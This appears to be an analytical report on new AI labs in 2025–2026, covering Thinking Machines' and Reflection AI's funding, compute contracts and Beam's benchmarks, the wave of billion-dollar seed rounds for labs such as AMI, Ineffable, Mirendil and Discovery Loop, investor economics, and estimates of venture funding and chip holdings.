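Thinking Machines plans to use far more computing power than these models needed. On March 10, 2026, Thinking Machines Lab (2026) announced that it would deploy at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, starting in early 2027. Nvidia also made a "significant investment" in the lab, according to the announcement, which did not give an amount.

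A gigawatt would be equivalent to about 800,000 H100s if the site had as many chips per megawatt as Mistral's near Paris. That is eight times the minimum for a serious competitor and almost half of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Renting that many H100s would cost $17.5 billion a year. The bill should be lower because Vera Rubin systems do more work per dollar, and the lab can install them in stages. But even at half that price, the seed round would pay for less than three months.

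This explains why the lab went back to investors. In September, The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions at Roughly $40 Billion* reported that the lab was seeking at least $1 billion at a pre-money valuation of at least $40 billion, with Accel in talks to lead. The Information soon raised the amount to $5–6 billion and added that Nvidia would supply about half. Most other outlets had already repeated the first figure when *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) pointed out the update. The details came from Andreessen Horowitz, which had briefed its own investors. The firm was well placed to know because it is an existing shareholder, but for the same reason it benefits if people believe in the higher valuation.

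The round does not seem to have closed by early December. DoNews wrote on November 6 that the lab had launched it the day before, seeking $5 billion at a $40 billion pre-money valuation. That item is weak evidence even for the launch, because an AI model wrote it and its headline implies that the lab already had the money. Стаценко wrote the same day that the lab was still preparing to raise the $5 billion.

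Nvidia's share is not final either. Half of the round would be $2.5–3 billion, but Forkast noted in September that this money might come on top of the $5–6 billion. If it is part of a $5 billion round, Nvidia would pay $2.5 billion for a 5–6% stake, in addition to the shares it already owns. The new investors together would own a ninth of a company worth $45 billion. The stake that seed investors bought for $2 billion would be worth about $6.7 billion on paper, before any dilution from shares Nvidia bought in March.

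A stake of that size would not let Nvidia outvote Murati. The lab would depend on Nvidia more as a supplier than as a shareholder, because it has built its plans around one generation of Nvidia's systems and could not easily get a gigawatt of chips elsewhere. Nvidia releases its own models, but it earns far more from chips and has little reason to hold back a large customer. The more immediate risk is that the lab cannot pay for the gigawatt. If the $5 billion arrives in full, it would cover three and a half to seven months' rent at the prices above. After that, the lab would need another round or many more customers than Tinker is known to have.

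## Reflection AI, 2024 to 2026: from coding agents to open-weight models

Thinking Machines Lab gives away its Inkling models to attract customers to a paid service. Reflection AI, a New York company that has raised about $4.6 billion, has also built its business on open-weight models. It released its first model, Beam, in October 2026, months later than planned. In the company's own tests, Beam was about a year behind the best closed models and also trailed the leading Chinese open models. Within a week of Beam's unveiling, the press reported that Nvidia was in talks to invest more in Reflection or buy it.

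### A coding startup changes direction

Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou left Google DeepMind and founded Reflection in March 2024. Antonoglou had worked on AlphaGo, the program that beat a Go champion in 2016. For a year they worked in secret on agents that could write software by themselves. According to Sacra, their first product, Asimov, helps engineers understand large codebases rather than writing new code for them. It ran on other companies' models.

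In October 2025, when Reflection had about 60 employees, Laskin presented a different plan. The company would train large open-weight models in the United States and become the "American DeepSeek", as TBPN Digest (2025) summarized his pitch. DeepSeek is the Chinese lab whose open reasoning model had startled the American AI industry that January.

The change was probably less abrupt than it looks. The founders specialize in reinforcement learning, and Reflection AI believes that doing it "at scale will unlock the next frontier of capability". That kind of training is hard to do on a model available only through another company's API. To build better agents this way, Reflection needed either its own model or an open one, and the best open models were Chinese.

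| Date | Round | Amount | Valuation | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By March 2025 | Seed | $25 million | – | – |
| March 2025 | Series A | $105 million | about $545 million | Lightspeed and Sequoia |
| October 2025 | Series B | $2 billion | $8 billion post-money | Nvidia |
| March 2026 | Series C | $2.5 billion | $27.5 billion post-money | Undisclosed |

The Series B terms come from a *New York Times* report that de Sa-Mota (2025) relayed in *AI Daily*. Investors valued Reflection at $6 billion before the new money, eleven times its valuation seven months earlier, although it had released no model of its own. Together they received a quarter of the company. Nvidia invested about $800 million for a stake of roughly 10%.

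The Series C attracted little attention. Khanna, writing for Reuters, relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report of the talks in March, and Laskin told CNBC in April that the valuation was $25 billion. JPMorgan reportedly took part through a program that invests in industries it considers important to national security. Reflection sold only 9% of the company this time. If Nvidia bought no more shares, its stake was worth about $2.5 billion on paper.

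### Selling a model that anyone can download

Laskin argues that open models give their users control. "The only way to own intelligence is, by definition, if it's open," he said when he unveiled Beam, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*. A company that uses a closed model sends its data to the developer and must accept the developer's prices and changes. If it has the weights, it can run the model on its own machines and alter it.

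Reflection's pitch is also that most of the open models people use are Chinese. Forlini (2026), in *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*, cites OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. The most used open models there came from DeepSeek, Z.ai, Xiaomi and Tencent. Nvidia's Nemotron was the leading American open model, and the next, OpenAI's gpt-oss, ranked nineteenth. Laskin argues that many firms cannot use the Chinese models because of legal exposure, compliance rules and doubts about the training data.

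This argument is strongest for governments, defense contractors and banks. A Chinese model that runs on a company's own machines does not need to send anything to China. Many American companies already use such models because they are cheap, as Marshall (2026) noted in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*. For those customers, Reflection also has to compete on price and quality.

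Reflection publishes its weights but keeps its datasets and full training process private, according to Particle News. A customer can therefore run and adjust Beam, but would struggle to build the next version. Reflection plans to sell its training expertise to companies, and to governments that want models of their own. Mistral, an earlier open-weight lab, earns money in much the same way.

Running the model for customers is a weaker source of profit because Beam's license allows free commercial use, so any cloud company can offer the same service. In Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a compressed version of the model produces 1,263 tokens per second on each Nvidia B300 chip while serving every user at a comfortable speed. At $6.25 per chip-hour, two and a half times the H100 price used so far, a million tokens would cost about $1.40 in chip time. Other hosts would face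 similar costs, and competition should push prices toward that level.

Nvidia can gain from Beam even if Reflection earns little, because customers need chips to run open models themselves. Shopifreaks' *Reflection seeks $2.5B raise at $25B valuation* (2026) describes Reflection as central to Nvidia's plan for an open alternative to Chinese models that runs on Nvidia hardware.

### A late first model

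Reflection originally aimed to release its large model in early 2026. From February its executives promised it for "later this year", and Antonoglou repeated this in July. The company unveiled Beam to early users on October 5 and released the weights on October 16. A chip shortage may have contributed to the delay, since Reflection's largest cluster only came into service in June. Beam may also not be the model Reflection first planned. According to FutureSearch, The Information reported that the company planned a first model in 2026 and a larger one in early 2027. Reflection says the larger one is already in training.

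Beam has 501 billion parameters, 23.4 billion of them active. Reflection trained it from scratch on 23.8 trillion tokens. Code made up 35% of the training text, and science, mathematics and engineering made up another 24%. The usual formula gives a training compute of 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the figure for Inkling.

Reflection also published how many chips it used, which few labs do. The first stage of training, on text, used 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for 21.9 days, or 3.2 million chip-hours. At $6.25 per chip-hour, that cost $20 million. The formula gives only $6 million under the earlier assumption that chips run at 40% of peak speed. The estimate is too low partly because Reflection's chips reached just 21%.

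Reinforcement learning then used about 10,500 chips for roughly four weeks, and the model made more than 100 million attempts at tasks. This stage took about 7 million chip-hours and cost $44 million, over twice as much as the first stage. For a model like this, an estimate based only on parameters and training text leaves out most of the cost. At the $11.46 per chip-hour that Google pays SpaceX, the two stages together would have cost almost $120 million instead of $64 million.

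Even the higher figure is less than 3% of what Reflection has raised. The Decoder reported that Arcee AI, a much smaller American company, trained an open model of about 400 billion parameters for roughly $20 million. That was about half of its venture capital. So an American open-weight lab doesn't need billions to produce a first model, though it may need them to catch up with the leading labs.

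### Beam against its rivals

Reflection compared Beam with other open models. These scores are percentages:

| Test | Beam | Inkling | GLM 5.2 | GLM 5.3 | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 (software engineering) | 43.3 | – | 44.0 | 61.0 | 68.0 | 74.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 80.1 | 63.8 | 81.0 | 88.2 | 88.3 | 90.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 90.6 | 87.2 | 91.2 | 91.7 | 93.5 | 90.9 |
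| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, no tools) | 36.0 | 29.7 | 40.5 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 39.1 |
| CritPt (research-level physics) | 16.3 | 5.4 | 20.9 | 19.1 | 23.4 | 14.3 |

Inkling has scores on four of these tests, and Beam beat it on all four. Beam came close to GLM 5.2, which Z.ai had released in July and replaced in August. Reflection concedes that Kimi K3 is more capable and emphasizes Beam's efficiency instead. During reinforcement learning, Reflection rewarded Beam for solving a task and penalized it for exceeding a set token budget.

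The company claims that Beam needs a quarter to a third of the computation of many models in its class. This is plausible, because the computation needed for an answer depends on both its length and the number of active parameters. GLM 5.2 has 40 billion active parameters, so if it wrote twice as many tokens as Beam, it would need 3.4 times the computation. But DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which scored far higher than Beam on both programming tests, activates only 16 billion parameters when it writes. It would have to write almost 50% more tokens than Beam to use as much computation.

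Reflection's comparison with other Western models was soon out of date. On October 15, the day before Beam's weights came out, Meta released Muse Spark Open and called it the most capable American open-weight model. Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Small in November. Beam first scored 30 on Artificial Analysis's combined index, placing tenth among open models, while the leader scored 46. After Artificial Analysis revised its scale, Beam scored about 17.7, compared with 30.6 for Inkling 2 Small and 46.5 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to FutureSearch.

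Beam was about eleven months behind the leading closed models on these tests, just inside the one-year standard for a serious competitor. In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 92% on GPQA Diamond and 37.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, slightly more than Beam. That same month, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 81% on SWE-bench Verified, the test of fixing software bugs, where Reflection reports 81.6% for Beam. However, Reflection ran Beam's tests itself, and Beam's weak result on the Artificial Analysis index makes such a narrow pass less convincing.

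### More chips than the money can cover

Reflection signed a $6.3 billion contract with SpaceX in June 2026 for GB300 chips at Colossus II. It pays about $150 million a month until 2029 (中财网, *Reflection签超10亿美元算力大单 锁定英伟达最新芯片*, 2026), and either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice. In July it added a $1 billion compute deal with the Amsterdam cloud company Nebius (Constantin, *Reflection signs a $1bn AI compute deal with Nebius*, 2026).

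The payments to SpaceX would be enough to rent about 82,000 H100s at $2.50 per hour each, or the equivalent of 45,000 at the price Google pays SpaceX. If the Nebius contract runs for three years, the two deals together provide 53,000 to 97,000 H100-equivalents. That is below the 100,000 minimum for a serious competitor, though perhaps only slightly.

Paying for the chips is harder. The two contracts total $7.3 billion, about 1.6 times the $4.6 billion Reflection has raised. Base pay for its roughly 230 employees might add $110 million a year at Thinking Machines' rates, which would bring spending on chips and base pay to about $2.2 billion a year. Even if Reflection had spent nothing before June 2026, its money would last only until the middle of 2028. The short notice period lets Reflection cancel and avoid the remaining payments, but it also lets SpaceX take the chips back for Grok.

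Governments are the most obvious customers for an American open model. In May 2026 Reflection agreed to supply models to the Department of Energy, whose program covers 17 national laboratories, and to the Pentagon for its classified networks. In August the White House exempted American open-weight models from pre-release security reviews. Reflection also plans to build a 250-megawatt data center in South Korea with the retail group Shinsegae. If the data center has as many chips per megawatt as Mistral's site near Paris, it would hold the equivalent of about 200,000 H100s.

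It is unclear who would pay for the Korean site. Shopifreaks, summarizing the *Wall Street Journal*, wrote in March that Reflection had committed several billion dollars to building Korean-language models. FutureSearch describes the Korean and American government agreements as memoranda without prices. Its median forecast for Reflection's annualized revenue at the end of 2027 is $60 million, equal to 12 days of the SpaceX rent, with a range from $5 million to $380 million.

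State of AI treats Reflection's first releases as a test of whether a venture-funded open frontier lab is viable. Beam shows that Reflection can train a respectable model, but the company does not yet have the chips, revenue or independently measured results of a serious competitor. FutureSearch gives Reflection an 8% chance of having the top-ranked open model at any point before 2028.

### Nvidia's offer

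The *Financial Times* reported on October 10 that Nvidia was in early talks with Reflection. According to Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake*, the options included buying the company, raising Nvidia's stake, supplying more chips, and a license-and-hire deal. Bloomberg's source mentioned only more investment or computing power and said the two sides had not agreed on terms. By mid-November some reports described the acquisition talks as advanced, but neither company had announced a deal.

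The founders still run Reflection and decide what it trains. A larger Nvidia investment could leave them in charge and give them chips they could not otherwise afford. But Nvidia makes a competing open model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, which scored 70.7% on SWE-bench Verified, against 81.6% for Reflection's Beam. Nvidia therefore has a reason to want Reflection's team as well as its chip orders.

A license-and-hire deal would end Reflection's independence, as Microsoft's 2024 deal ended Inflection's. It would also be riskier for Nvidia than such deals were in 2024, because the Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its agreement with Groq to avoid an antitrust review.

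## 2026: billion-dollar first rounds become common

In 2026 several labs raised a billion dollars within months of starting, as Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab had done. Reflection AI, by contrast, had raised $130 million and spent a year on a different product before its first billion-dollar round. Most of the new founders believed that some other method would overtake language models or make them much cheaper to build, and did not want to train a larger one.

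| Date (2026) | Lab | Amount | Valuation | Research aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Humans& | $480 million seed | $4.48 billion | AI that helps groups of people work together |
| January | Flapping Airplanes | $180 million seed | about $1.5 billion | Training with less data and compute |
| March | AMI Labs | $1.03 billion seed | $3.5 billion pre-money | World models |
| April | Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1 billion seed | $5.1 billion post-money | Learning from experience alone |
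| June | Mirendil | $200 million seed | about $1 billion | Agents that do AI research |
| October | Flapping Airplanes | $1 billion | $6 billion | As above |
| November | Mirendil | $1 billion Series A | $5 billion, in earlier talks | As above |
| December | Discovery Loop | $1.2 billion seed | about $10 billion, in earlier talks | Automated experiments |

The founders of Humans& came from Anthropic, xAI and Google (Dotan, 2026, *Capital-Intensive 'Coconut' Rounds Upend the Traditional Venture Funding Model*). Press reports described its planned product as similar to a messaging app, with a model that asks users questions and remembers the answers. If the product works, Humans& will compete mainly with other makers of workplace software, though it also planned to train its own models.

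### World models

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued for years that language models are a dead end. His Paris company, AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence), raised $1.03 billion four months after it started. It is developing models that learn from real-world sensor data, according to Pipeline Road's *Largest Seed Rounds in Past Six Months Go to AI Companies* (2026).

A language model predicts the next word fragment in a text. A world model takes a scene, usually captured on video or by sensors, and predicts what it will look like a moment later, for instance where a bouncing ball will be. If the model can also predict the effects of actions, a robot can compare the likely results of several movements before making one. LeCun's version predicts a compact summary of the next scene instead of every pixel, so it can leave out details nobody could predict, such as the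 exact movement of leaves.

AMI's first customers would probably be makers of robots, vehicles and industrial equipment, who don't need a model that writes good code. AMI would compete with the frontier labs only if LeCun is right that text alone cannot produce general intelligence. World models are also a crowded field. In September, Dina (2026) reported in *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M* that former Google DeepMind researchers who worked on its Genie world model were in talks to raise up to $700 million for a startup called Emulate.

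### Learning without human data

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo at DeepMind, left to start Ineffable Intelligence in London. In April the company raised $1.1 billion, which Cooley's *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026) calls Europe's largest seed round. Sequoia and Lightspeed led the round. Nvidia, Google and the British government's Sovereign AI Fund also took part, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ineffable Intelligence raises $1.1B at $5.1B valuation to build an AI ‘superlearner’* (2026).

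Silver's method is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. Leading language models already go through it after learning from text. Silver's "superlearner" would instead start with no human data and discover everything, from motor skills to science, by acting in simulated environments.

The best evidence that this can work comes from Go. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, which explains why Sequoia invested, Huang and Lin point to AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself. They say that removing human games raised the program's Elo rating from about 3,700 to over 5,000. With that gap, the older program would win about one game in 1,800. But DeepMind's 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero gives a rating of about 4,860 for AlphaGo Master, an intermediate version that started from human games. Most of the improvement therefore came from other changes, such as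 a better network and training method.

Go also has exact rules and a clear winner, so a computer can simulate millions of games and score each one correctly. Nobody has a comparable simulator for medicine or engineering, and it is unclear what reward would lead a system to discover physics. Huang and Lin themselves call the bet "genuinely contrarian".

If Ineffable succeeded, it would compete directly with the frontier labs, since its stated goal is superintelligence. It would need more computing power first. At $2.50 per chip-hour, its entire seed round would rent about 50,000 H100s for a year, half the minimum for a serious competitor. Stanciuc (2026) reported in June, in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, that Ineffable gets Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips through Google's cloud.

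Ineffable Intelligence has also kept hiring experienced people. In September it added six "cofounders", four of them Silver's former DeepMind colleagues (Kahn 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). Three of the four had worked with him on AlphaStar, which beat top players at the video game StarCraft II.

### Learning from less data

Brothers Ben and Asher Spector started Flapping Airplanes in San Francisco in late 2025 with Aidan Smith. Their aim is close to Sutskever's at Safe Superintelligence, because both labs think current models need far too many examples. But Flapping Airplanes plans to sell its methods to other companies, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*. The lab had no product when Index Ventures and Lux Capital led its $1 billion round in October.

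Asher Spector argues that demand for AI will outgrow the supply of both chips and data. The company is therefore also writing its own version of the software that runs Nvidia's graphics chips, and he says that even 10% more performance per chip would be very valuable. The chip leases described earlier support this claim: Anthropic is due to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month from December, so another 10% of capacity at that price would cost it about $3.7 billion a year.

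Under this plan, success would make Flapping Airplanes a supplier to the frontier labs. The companies that own or rent the most chips would benefit most from better chip software. A large breakthrough in learning from little data could change that by letting Flapping Airplanes train a strong model of its own without a huge cluster.

Other startups want to replace the hardware. Unconventional AI, which launched at a $4.5 billion valuation, bought the Israeli chip startup NeuReality in October, according to KSL's *Unconventional AI buys Israeli chip startup NeuReality to speed product development*. CryptoRank's *The Largest Recent Seed Rounds Are All For AI Companies* lists Unconventional AI's December 2025 seed round at $475 million.

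### Agents that do AI research

Mirendil wants AI agents to do most of the work of an AI lab. Its chief executive, Behnam Neyshabur, co-led a research team at Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Harsh Mehta, built the first version of Anthropic's internal AI research platform (Rojas, 2026, *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch*). Kleiner Perkins co-led both of Mirendil's rounds, and Google is both an investor and the company's cloud supplier.

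In October, between the two rounds, Mirendil reported that one researcher working with agents had pretrained a model from scratch in three and a half months for less than $10 million in compute. That cost covers experiments, the final run, data processing and the agents' use of AI models. Agents wrote more than 99% of the code.

The cost is impressively low, but it limits how large the model can be. At $2.50 per chip-hour, $10 million would pay for about 5.7 × 10²⁴ operations, or about half the compute of Inkling's training run, even if Mirendil had spent it all on the final run. The low cost does not show that agents could manage a frontier-scale project, where a failed run can waste tens of millions of dollars.

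Mirendil's platform, Lor, uses models from Anthropic and OpenAI as well as open models and Mirendil's own. If it succeeds, Mirendil could train frontier models or sell Lor to other labs. But for now Mirendil relies partly on the companies it would have to overtake, and Anthropic has its own research platform.

Noeri, a lab led by the Stanford professors Yejin Choi and Carlos Guestrin, is also working on AI that improves itself. It launched in November with $110 million from investors including Menlo Ventures and Nvidia, according to Dina (2026), in *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI*. A first round that large would have been very unusual in most years.

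### Discovery Loop

The largest seed round of 2026 on this list closed in December, when Discovery Loop raised $1.2 billion. Jeff Dean announced it on December 2 in *Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026). He had started the company in August with Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals, all from Google.

Few founding teams have a record comparable to Discovery Loop's. Dean joined Google in 1999, co-founded the Google Brain research group and became the company's chief scientist. He and Ghemawat designed much of the software that lets Google run one program across thousands of machines. Vinyals co-led Gemini. In 2016, Le and Barret Zoph, later of Thinking Machines Lab, published a system in which one neural network proposed designs for others and learned from how well those designs performed. Discovery Loop is applying the same idea to much more of the research process.

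Discovery Loop wants to automate the cycle of proposing an experiment, running it, studying the results and trying again. Stanciuc (2026), in *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research*, describes a plan for agents to run thousands of experiments at once, starting with the company's own machine-learning work, where each experiment is a program that returns a number. Medicines and solar cells are later targets, but experiments on them require laboratories, and clinical trials take years no matter how quickly an agent can design them.

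Dean writes that the team built its own infrastructure within days of the launch. The infrastructure includes a version control system that tracks code changes, a file system spread over many machines, a scheduler for experiments, and software that lets agents and people write code together. Because the company controls these tools, it can record what each experiment did and use the results to improve the system automatically.

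By December Discovery Loop had run more than 5,000 "automated improvement loops", in which agents tried to improve its models, infrastructure or other parts of its research. This was roughly 50 a day. The count is a poor measure of progress because Dean does not define a loop or report how many led to improvements. A loop might be anything from a one-line code change to a week of model training.

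He also writes that staff are "at least 10x as productive per person" as in other places the team has seen. He cites "various metrics" without naming them, so outsiders cannot check the claim. The company has begun sharing early results with a small group of other companies, which could eventually provide better evidence.

Discovery Loop raised about $28 million for each of its 43 staff. Dean says the team held more than 400 in-person interviews, mostly in a café, before it had an office. The company is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' interests.

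Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures led the round. Lightspeed, Kleiner Perkins, Doerr Capital and Alphabet also invested; all four founders had just left Alphabet's subsidiary Google. More than 200 individuals took part, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and LeCun, who runs a competing neolab. Discovery Loop did not disclose a valuation, but Stanciuc cites an August report of talks at about $10 billion. At that pre-money valuation, $1.2 billion would buy about 11% of the company.

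Discovery Loop could end up in either market. If its agents discover better ways to train models, it could build a frontier model or sell the methods to a lab with more chips. It has enough money to rent about 55,000 H100s for a year. If the agents prove more useful in chemistry or engineering, its rivals will be companies that sell research tools and new materials.

### Why investors pay these prices

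Investors mostly judge the founders because there is no product to examine. Huang and Lin devote much of their case for Ineffable to Silver's past work and write that he has "ignored more consensus, more correctly," than almost anyone in AI. A strong record is evidence of talent, but Silver and Dean built theirs at Google, where they had the company's chips and thousands of colleagues.

The possible return is also very large. Radical Ventures expects most neolabs to fail to reach the frontier but thinks that one success could pay for a whole portfolio. If an investor buys into a lab at a $5 billion post-money valuation, later rounds halve the investor's stake, and the lab is eventually worth $500 billion, the investor gets back 50 times the original investment. A 2% chance of that outcome is enough to break even on average, even if every other outcome returns nothing. At a $10 billion valuation,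 breaking even requires a 4% chance.

If one neolab in 40 (2.5%) reached the frontier, an investor who bought equal stakes in all of them at a valuation of $5 billion each would gain only 25% after years of waiting. Investors who pay such prices must therefore think they can pick the winners, that several labs will succeed, or that the losers will still be worth something.

When an AI lab falls short, its investors usually need a buyout to get any money back. In Radical's middle scenario, a neolab ends in a sale or a hiring deal rather than reaching the frontier. Venture investors normally hold preferred shares, which repay them before the founders receive anything from a sale. If Ineffable's investors have that right and no later investor ranks ahead of them, they would recover the full $1.1 billion they invested even if the company sold for only that amount, which is less than a quarter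 of its valuation.

AMD's purchase of World Labs shows that investors can make a good profit from a deal that ends a lab's independence. Fei-Fei Li, who created the ImageNet database that helped start the deep learning boom, co-founded World Labs to build world models. In September 2026 the chip maker AMD agreed to buy it for $8.2 billion in shares, about eight times what the startup had raised (Oreskovic, 2026, *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li*). Li will become AMD's chief scientist. The companies expected to close the deal by the end of the year if regulators approved it.

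Radical warns that there are few natural buyers for these labs, that regulators are paying more attention to hiring deals, and that some of those deals leave little for investors. In its worst case, a lab runs out of money and confidence while established companies offer its researchers ten times their pay. The labs of 2026 raised money too recently for many to have reached that point.

Investors are also afraid of missing out. Aydin Senkut of the venture firm Felicis told Fortune (2025) that investing too late or in the wrong sector could wipe out returns. This fear encourages firms to commit before there is much to examine. Dotan says venture firms now also use the size of their seed investments to promote themselves.

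### When a billion dollars is a "seed"

Investors traditionally funded startups in stages. A small seed round paid for a first test, and the company got more money only if the test went well. Dotan notes that this limited investors' losses and gave early employees a reason to stay, since their shares could still rise a lot in value. A researcher who joins a lab valued at $5 billion needs that valuation to reach $50 billion for a tenfold gain, ignoring dilution.

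S. Somasegar of Madrona Ventures told Dotan that "the notion of seed is all over the place now", with first rounds ranging from $1 million to $1 billion. Garfinkle (2025), in *The oxymoron of Mira Murati’s reported $2 billion seed round*, compared a multibillion-dollar seed to "jumbo shrimp". The largest seed round of 2015 was $50 million, according to the data company PitchBook. Garfinkle also pointed to earlier failures, such as the video service Quibi, which raised more than $1 billion before it launched, then closed within a year.

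The criticism of the word "seed" is fair, because it now means only that a round came first, not how much the company has raised or what it has shown. Whether the rounds are unwise depends on the cost of a lab's first test, which may require thousands of chips. Some labs still raise money in stages, but in much larger sums than before. Mirendil published its model between its $200 million and $1 billion rounds, while AMI, Ineffable and Discovery Loop each raised $1 billion or more at once.

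Very large first rounds remain rare. In *AI Is the Clear Outlier at the Seed Stage Right Now*, Walker compared 1,346 American seed rounds by sector and found that only AI infrastructure, which includes companies building new general models, differed greatly from the other sectors. CryptoRank, which republishes Crunchbase data, counts 27 seed rounds above $100 million worldwide between January 2025 and spring 2026.

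### Counting the neolabs

Radical counts more than 40 neolabs with $40 billion in funding, but it benefits if the field looks large and promising. It co-led Discovery Loop's round, held shares in World Labs and invites neolab founders to contact it for funding. The biggest rounds are public and easy to check, though the total also depends on which companies Radical calls neolabs.

By its count, eight neolabs in North America and Europe had raised at least $1 billion in a single round since the start of 2025. The count seems to predate the autumn of 2026. If so, Flapping Airplanes, Mirendil and Discovery Loop would bring the number to eleven. Radical's comparisons imply that neolabs raised about $37 billion in one year, most of it in the last two quarters. Even so, OpenAI, Anthropic and the self-driving company Waymo took 83% of all venture funding in February 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

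Investors have put less than the $40 billion into challengers to OpenAI and Anthropic. Radical puts funding for neolabs that pursue general intelligence at only $15 billion, even including developers of world models. Much of the rest presumably went to specialized labs in fields such as biology, robotics and materials, which could succeed without competing with frontier models.

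## Where the money, chips and researchers came from

Neolabs raised $40 billion over three years, according to Radical Ventures. OpenAI raised three times as much in a single round in March 2026. The size of these sums alone doesn't show whether the money funded new competitors or only bid up the price of existing chips and researchers.

### Money

Venture capital funding set a record in the first quarter of 2026. Crunchbase first counted $297 billion, according to CryptoRank's *Q1 2026 Shatters Venture Funding Records* (2026). CryptoRank's *These 3 Charts Show How Venture Capital Has Concentrated At The Top* (2026) reproduces a later Crunchbase article with slightly revised figures, in which OpenAI raised $122 billion, Anthropic $30 billion, xAI $20 billion and Waymo $16 billion. Those four rounds total $188 billion, or 63% of Crunchbase's first count. KPMG (2026) counted $330.9 billion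 for the quarter, which would lower the share to 57%.

OpenAI and Anthropic received $152 billion of the $188 billion. xAI, the only entrant among the four, raised its money weeks before SpaceX acquired it, and Waymo builds self-driving cars. The quarter's largest neolab rounds, raised by Reflection AI, AMI Labs, Humans& and Flapping Airplanes, add up to $4.2 billion, or 1.4% of Crunchbase's total.

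The totals since each company's founding are less lopsided:

| | Equity raised | Counted through |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $193 billion | November 2026 |
| Anthropic | $124 billion | June 2026 |
| Neolabs | about $43 billion | December 2026 |
| xAI | about $37 billion | January 2026 |
| Mistral | about $7 billion, including some debt | September 2026 |

The first two rows start from PitchBook's (2026) totals for the end of June. OpenAI's row also includes the $11 billion it reportedly received on November 6 at a $1.25 trillion valuation, in a round that could bring in up to $9 billion more (Deutscher, 2026). The neolab row adds the autumn rounds of Flapping Airplanes, Mirendil and Discovery Loop to Radical's count.

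On these figures, entrants have raised a little over a fifth of the $404 billion, or about 14% if xAI is left out. Their share of all spending on frontier models is smaller, because the figures omit Google and Meta, which pay for their labs out of profits. Radical's neolab total also depends on which companies are counted. Project Prometheus, a company backed by Jeff Bezos that works on AI for the physical world, raised $6.2 billion in its first funding in November 2025, according to CryptoRank (2025). Including or excluding it would change the total by about 15%.

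The gap narrowed for a while in the third quarter of 2026. Huxiu's *2026年前三季度全球初创融资达6790亿美元* (2026), which draws on Crunchbase, reports no giant rounds that quarter but a record 27 of $1 billion or more. SSI's $5 billion and Mistral's roughly $3.5 billion were among the largest. Together they made up 5% of the quarter's $170.9 billion total, a KPMG figure reported in Financial News' *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (2026). A year earlier, xAI and Mistral had raised $7.3 billion of a $97 billion total, or 7.5%, based on figures in The Star's *AI venture funding continued to surge in third quarter, data shows* (2025). These comparisons cover only the biggest rounds, but they don't show entrants taking a growing share.

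Venture funding was growing so fast that AI labs could raise far more without other startups getting less. It reached $698.3 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, twice as much as a year before, according to Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026). In *Four AI giants just raised $188 billion*, Fritjofsson and Sellers (2026) point out that the $112 billion that went to other companies in the first quarter was in line with recent quarterly highs. They work at Creandum, a venture firm that wants founders to keep pitching, but their arithmetic is sound.

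*Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026) reports that the number of deals fell 23% worldwide over the three quarters, and that AI companies took 82.7% of the money in American deals. Fewer companies are therefore getting funded, and it is harder to raise money outside AI. Neolabs can have caused only a small part of this, since their rounds made up so little of the total.

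Much of the new money came from corporations rather than traditional venture firms. Huxiu puts corporate investors' share of American AI venture funding at 87.9%. Figures of this kind usually count the whole of any round that included a corporation, so the corporations' own contribution was smaller, though still very large. Nvidia, the investor best known for backing new labs, bought more than $40 billion of stakes in AI companies in the first four months of 2026. According to press reports, most of that, $30 billion, went to OpenAI, an established lab whose round also included $50 billion from Amazon.

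### Who has the chips

Epoch AI estimates that five labs together had the equivalent of 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025. SpaceXAI, the only new entrant among them, had 10% of that. To calculate H100 equivalents, Epoch AI divides each chip's peak speed by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. Labs rarely publish how many chips they have, so the researchers often infer the number from electricity use or spending, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) acknowledges some guesswork. SpaceXAI's estimate is one of the more certain ones, with a range of 551,000 to 700,000 H100 equivalents.

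Epoch AI has no estimates for the other entrants, but their contracts allow rough ones:

| Entrant | Basis | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Data center near Paris | 35,000 |
| Reflection AI | Contracts with SpaceX and Nebius | 53,000–97,000 |
| Thinking Machines | Google Cloud contract and 5,000 B300 chips | 53,000–173,000 |
| SSI | Estimate from its plan to grow tenfold | 23,000 |
| Total | | 164,000–328,000 |

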